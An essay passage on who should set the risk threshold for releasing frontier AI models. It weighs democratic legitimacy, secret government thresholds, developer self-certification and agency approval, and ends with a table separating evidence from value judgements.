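A surgeon usually understands an operation better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to take the risk. By a similar argument, people who might die in an attack that an AI model made easier should have some say in how much danger is acceptable, even if the developer would estimate the danger more accurately.

The people affected by a frontier model's release can't each give consent as a patient can, because one person's refusal would stop every release. They need to decide collectively, normally through elected representatives. An article in Just Security calls for democratic control of frontier AI, and some developers accept part of the argument. According to Just Security's article on the executive order, an OpenAI executive told Politico that no single company should make such decisions alone.

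A public threshold can still be too strict or too weak. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and says that applying the government's apparent standard for Fable 5 to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Voters might also demand strict limits after a frightening incident, or weak ones if they expected most of the victims to live abroad.

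The threshold can also be secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the classified American threshold moves decisions about access out of open politics and into national security. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A secret rule written by officials and a few companies gives the people at risk little more say than a company's own rule would, and perhaps less, since developers at least publish their frameworks.

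The legitimacy argument therefore supports a threshold that the public can see, debate and change through its representatives. By itself, it doesn't require an agency to approve each model. American carmakers certify their own cars, but a public authority writes the standards. A legislature could similarly set the highest acceptable risk, require strong evidence and let developers judge whether their models qualify. To justify taking that judgement away from developers, supporters of approval still need to show that developers would judge badly and that an agency would do better.

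### Evidence and values

| Premise | What the evidence supports | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | nobody can recall published weights; the scale of the worst harm is a forecast | how much weight to give an unlikely disaster |
| Developers accept too much risk | they have incentives to do so, though they sometimes hold models back | how much risk to others is too much |
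| A public body would judge better | it lacks the commercial conflict; its greater skill is unproven | whether to fear company or government power more |
| Benefits outweigh delay | delay has real costs, but nobody can yet measure the harm that approval would prevent | how to weigh lost benefits against a catastrophe |
| Approval is lawful and workable | a release rule misses internal use and many foreign models; no court has ruled on approval | how much freedom to give up for safety |
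| People at risk should have a say | evidence can show who is at risk | whether exposure to a risk gives them that right |

More research could narrow the disagreement over the third and fourth premises. An agency could review models for a year without a veto, record which ones it would have refused, and compare those decisions with what happened after release. The trial would show a good deal about delay and ordinary mistakes, but probably little about disasters too rare to occur in a year.
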